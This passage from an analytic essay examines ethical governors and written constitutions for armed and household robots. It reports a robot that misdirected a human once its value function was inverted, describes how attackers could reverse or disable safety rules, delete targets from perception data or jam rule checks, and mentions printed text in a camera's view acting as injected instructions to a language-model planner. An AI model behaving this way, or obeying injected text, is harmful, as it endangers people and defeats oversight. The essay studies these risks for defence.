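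The researchers then changed one line of code. When the robot maximised its own value instead of the human's, it went to the rewarded button itself and sometimes blocked the human's way. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's value, the robot became aggressive. It pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one, and did nothing if the human was already heading for the wrong one.

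The experiment shows that software that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. It does not show how easily an attacker could change the line of code, because the researchers had full access to it. The prediction was also very simple, since the assistant assumed the human would always go where it pointed.

Arkin's governor would be harder to reverse this way. It can only block or modify shots that other software proposes, so disabling it removes a safeguard without giving the robot a new aim. The program that estimates damage is more vulnerable because it searches for the least harmful release position, and an attacker who reversed that search would make it look for the most harmful one. The prohibitions and the limit on collateral damage would still apply unless the attacker changed them too.

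Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicitly ethical robots are especially vulnerable because a few rules control so much of their behaviour. This is a good argument about a household robot, which without those rules might have no model of how to hurt its owner, but it is weaker for a robot that already has a gun and software to aim it. A small set of rules is also easier than a large program to sign, store in read-only memory and compare with a trusted copy.

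One possible defence is to make the robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) described a design in which a failed check disables the robot. In the 2018 version of their paper, a failed check disables only the ethical rules, and the robot continues without them. The 2018 design would be disastrous on an armed robot, because an enemy could disable the rules by jamming the connection. Vanderelst and Winfield did not expect either design to stop determined hackers. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, published on Robohub, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure.

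### Klincewicz's argument from complexity

The philosopher Michał Klincewicz argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015) that software capable of ethical decisions must be very complex. Complex software has more bugs, some of which let hackers in, and hacked weapons would do more harm than the human misconduct they were meant to prevent. He therefore concludes that armies should never deploy weapons that rely on such software.

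He expects complexity because of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter in a given situation. He illustrates it with robots imagined by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The first has to save a battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot tries to work out every consequence of moving the wagon, including the effect on the colour of the walls, and is still calculating when the bomb explodes. A third runs out of time identifying all the consequences that don't matter. A weapon that has to foresee the lethal consequences of a shot faces the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

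A narrow rule partly avoids this problem. To apply the 50-metre rule, the sentry has to find people and measure distances, but it doesn't have to evaluate every effect of firing. Klincewicz is still right about any robot with broader duties, because recognising civilians and judging whether an attack is proportionate both require complex software.

The step from complexity to hacking is less certain, because the risk depends on how much of the code can affect the gun. At one exploitable bug per 10,000 lines, a million-line program has about 100. If a secure barrier lets only 10,000 of those lines control the gun, only about one of the bugs gives an attacker direct access to it. The HACMS helicopter's compartments kept a red team away from the flight controls for six weeks. That is evidence that such barriers can work and against Klincewicz's claim that no computer system is safe from a break-in,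 though it can't disprove the claim. His argument still applies to perception software, because an attacker who controls it can delete the woman from the list without touching the governor.

Klincewicz also considers cutting all communication with the weapon. He concedes that this would make hijacking difficult, but thinks it would limit the weapon to stable, predictable places such as open desert or sea. Malware could still infect the weapon, as it did the offline computers at Creech.

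The last step of Klincewicz's argument has the least support. In a note, he acknowledges assuming that hacked weapons would do significantly more harm than soldiers who break the rules. That comparison depends on how many weapons an attacker could take over, how long the attacker could control them and how often soldiers commit crimes. His argument is a strong reason to limit what one attack can reach, but it does not justify a complete ban without those numbers.

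### Matthias and the operator's interests

Even if nobody hacks the governor, the robot's owner may not want it to work, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work because he loses the engine if it fails, but ethical rules can make it harder for the owner of an armed robot to win a battle. Matthias also argues that the design confuses laws and rules of engagement with moral rules, and leaves no room for conscience or dissent.

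The conflict of interest could affect which faults get repaired. If the sentry does not fire at an obvious attacker, its operators will complain the same day, but if it fails to detect civilians, it seems to work until someone investigates a death. An army could therefore correct excessive caution much faster than excessive readiness to fire, without anyone intending that. The message to military lawyers that Arkin described would help against deliberate misuse, but the machine would not send one when it failed to detect a civilian.

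In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias added that the rules themselves can conflict. He cited rules of engagement for Kosovo that Arkin reproduces in his book. One protects civilians and civilian objects, while another, as Matthias reads it, makes any aircraft in the enemy's airspace a legitimate target. In Arkin's design, a prohibition always overrides an obligation, so the governor would block an attack on an airliner, but only if the perception software recognised it as one.

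Matthias proposes publishing the code and having independent people design the moral component. Publication would let outsiders find bugs, but it would also show an enemy how to stay just inside the rules. Inspectors with access to the secret code could provide some of the same scrutiny. They would also need maintenance records and sensor data, since four of the sentry's five faults can't be found by reading the rules.

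### Robots with written constitutions

The idea of programmed ethics has spread beyond weapons. Arkin told Weng in an interview that he meant his architecture to be general, and that his group was using a version of the governor in health care. A more recent approach gives a robot its rules in ordinary language. This became practical once language models could plan a robot's tasks, because these models are much better than Dennett's robots at picking out what matters in an everyday scene.

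In January 2024 Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, a system in which a language model chose tasks for a group of robots. The researchers gave the model a "robot constitution". It began with a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and it ruled out tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. To back up these rules, the researchers made the robots stop if the force on their joints passed a limit, and had a supervisor with a physical off switch keep them in sight.

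In March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published a test called the ASIMOV benchmark, which they built partly from hospital reports of injuries. They also had software generate sets of rules, called constitutions, from such data and amend rules that proved too crude. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements agreed with people's in 84.3 per cent of cases, more than with human-written rules or no rules. Agreement is probably higher for ordinary chores, because the researchers designed the questions around undesirable situations. The result concerns the model's judgement, so it provides no evidence about how a robot would behave with a dirty camera or a worn arm.

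A written constitution has the same weakness as the sentry's rules, since the model can apply it only to what the sensors deliver. A language model may also treat text in the camera's view as a new instruction, as in the 2026 experiment with printed notes described earlier, whereas an attacker has to get into the governor's memory to change its rules. AutoRT's combination therefore seems wise for any robot that can hurt someone, because the model can weigh unusual situations while simple code and a physical switch enforce the limits that no text should be able to change.

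### Who answers for an unforeseen fault

If the sentry kills the woman its camera missed, someone will ask who is to blame. Lin and colleagues list candidates ranging from the manufacturer to the field commander and even the machine itself. Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which nobody had enough control over a learning machine to deserve the blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an autonomous weapon could kill a noncombatant without anyone being morally responsible, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

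The case for a gap is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* points out that their behaviour depends partly on experiences their designers cannot predict or control. The sentry's governor doesn't learn, but its makers still could not have foreseen that a particular woman would cross behind an intruder on a hot day.

It is fair to hold a commander responsible in advance for what a weapon does only if the commander knows the risks. Commanders are usually said to take responsibility by deciding where, when and against which targets to use the weapon, and Arkin's governor allows no shot until someone has accepted that responsibility. But a commander who has read that a sentry fails to recognise 2 per cent of civilians has not knowingly accepted the risk if a fault raises that figure to 30 per cent.

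A type of fault can be foreseeable even when a particular fault is not. Perhaps nobody foresaw that this sentry's camera would get dusty that afternoon, but everyone who works with field robots knows that cameras get dusty. The person who set the inspection interval can therefore be held responsible, as can the designers if they gave the sentry no way to detect a dirty lens. The maintenance crew may be responsible for a worn mount, and the programmers and testers for old data. The enemy bears much of the blame for spoofing and malware, but the army still has to explain why the sentry acted on an unsigned signal or accepted altered rules.

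Many accidents that look unforeseen turn out to have been foreseen. Somebody had found the weakness before the deaths at Dhahran, the B-2 crash on Guam and the loss of the Tornado, but the people who needed to know either never heard about it or did not act on it. The responsibility gap is therefore probably smaller than Sparrow's argument suggests. A more common difficulty is that many people each contributed a little, so no single person seems to deserve severe punishment.

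Some harm will remain that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Matthias compares it to an earthquake that destroys a properly built house. For damages, he suggests a legal fiction that treats the machine as responsible, much as the law treats a company, with insurance paid for out of the value the machine produces. An army has no such earnings, but it could set money aside and pay the woman's family without first proving who was at fault. Criminal guilt, however, usually requires a person who knew about the danger or should have known. Matthias does not expect machines to meet the conditions for guilt in the near future.
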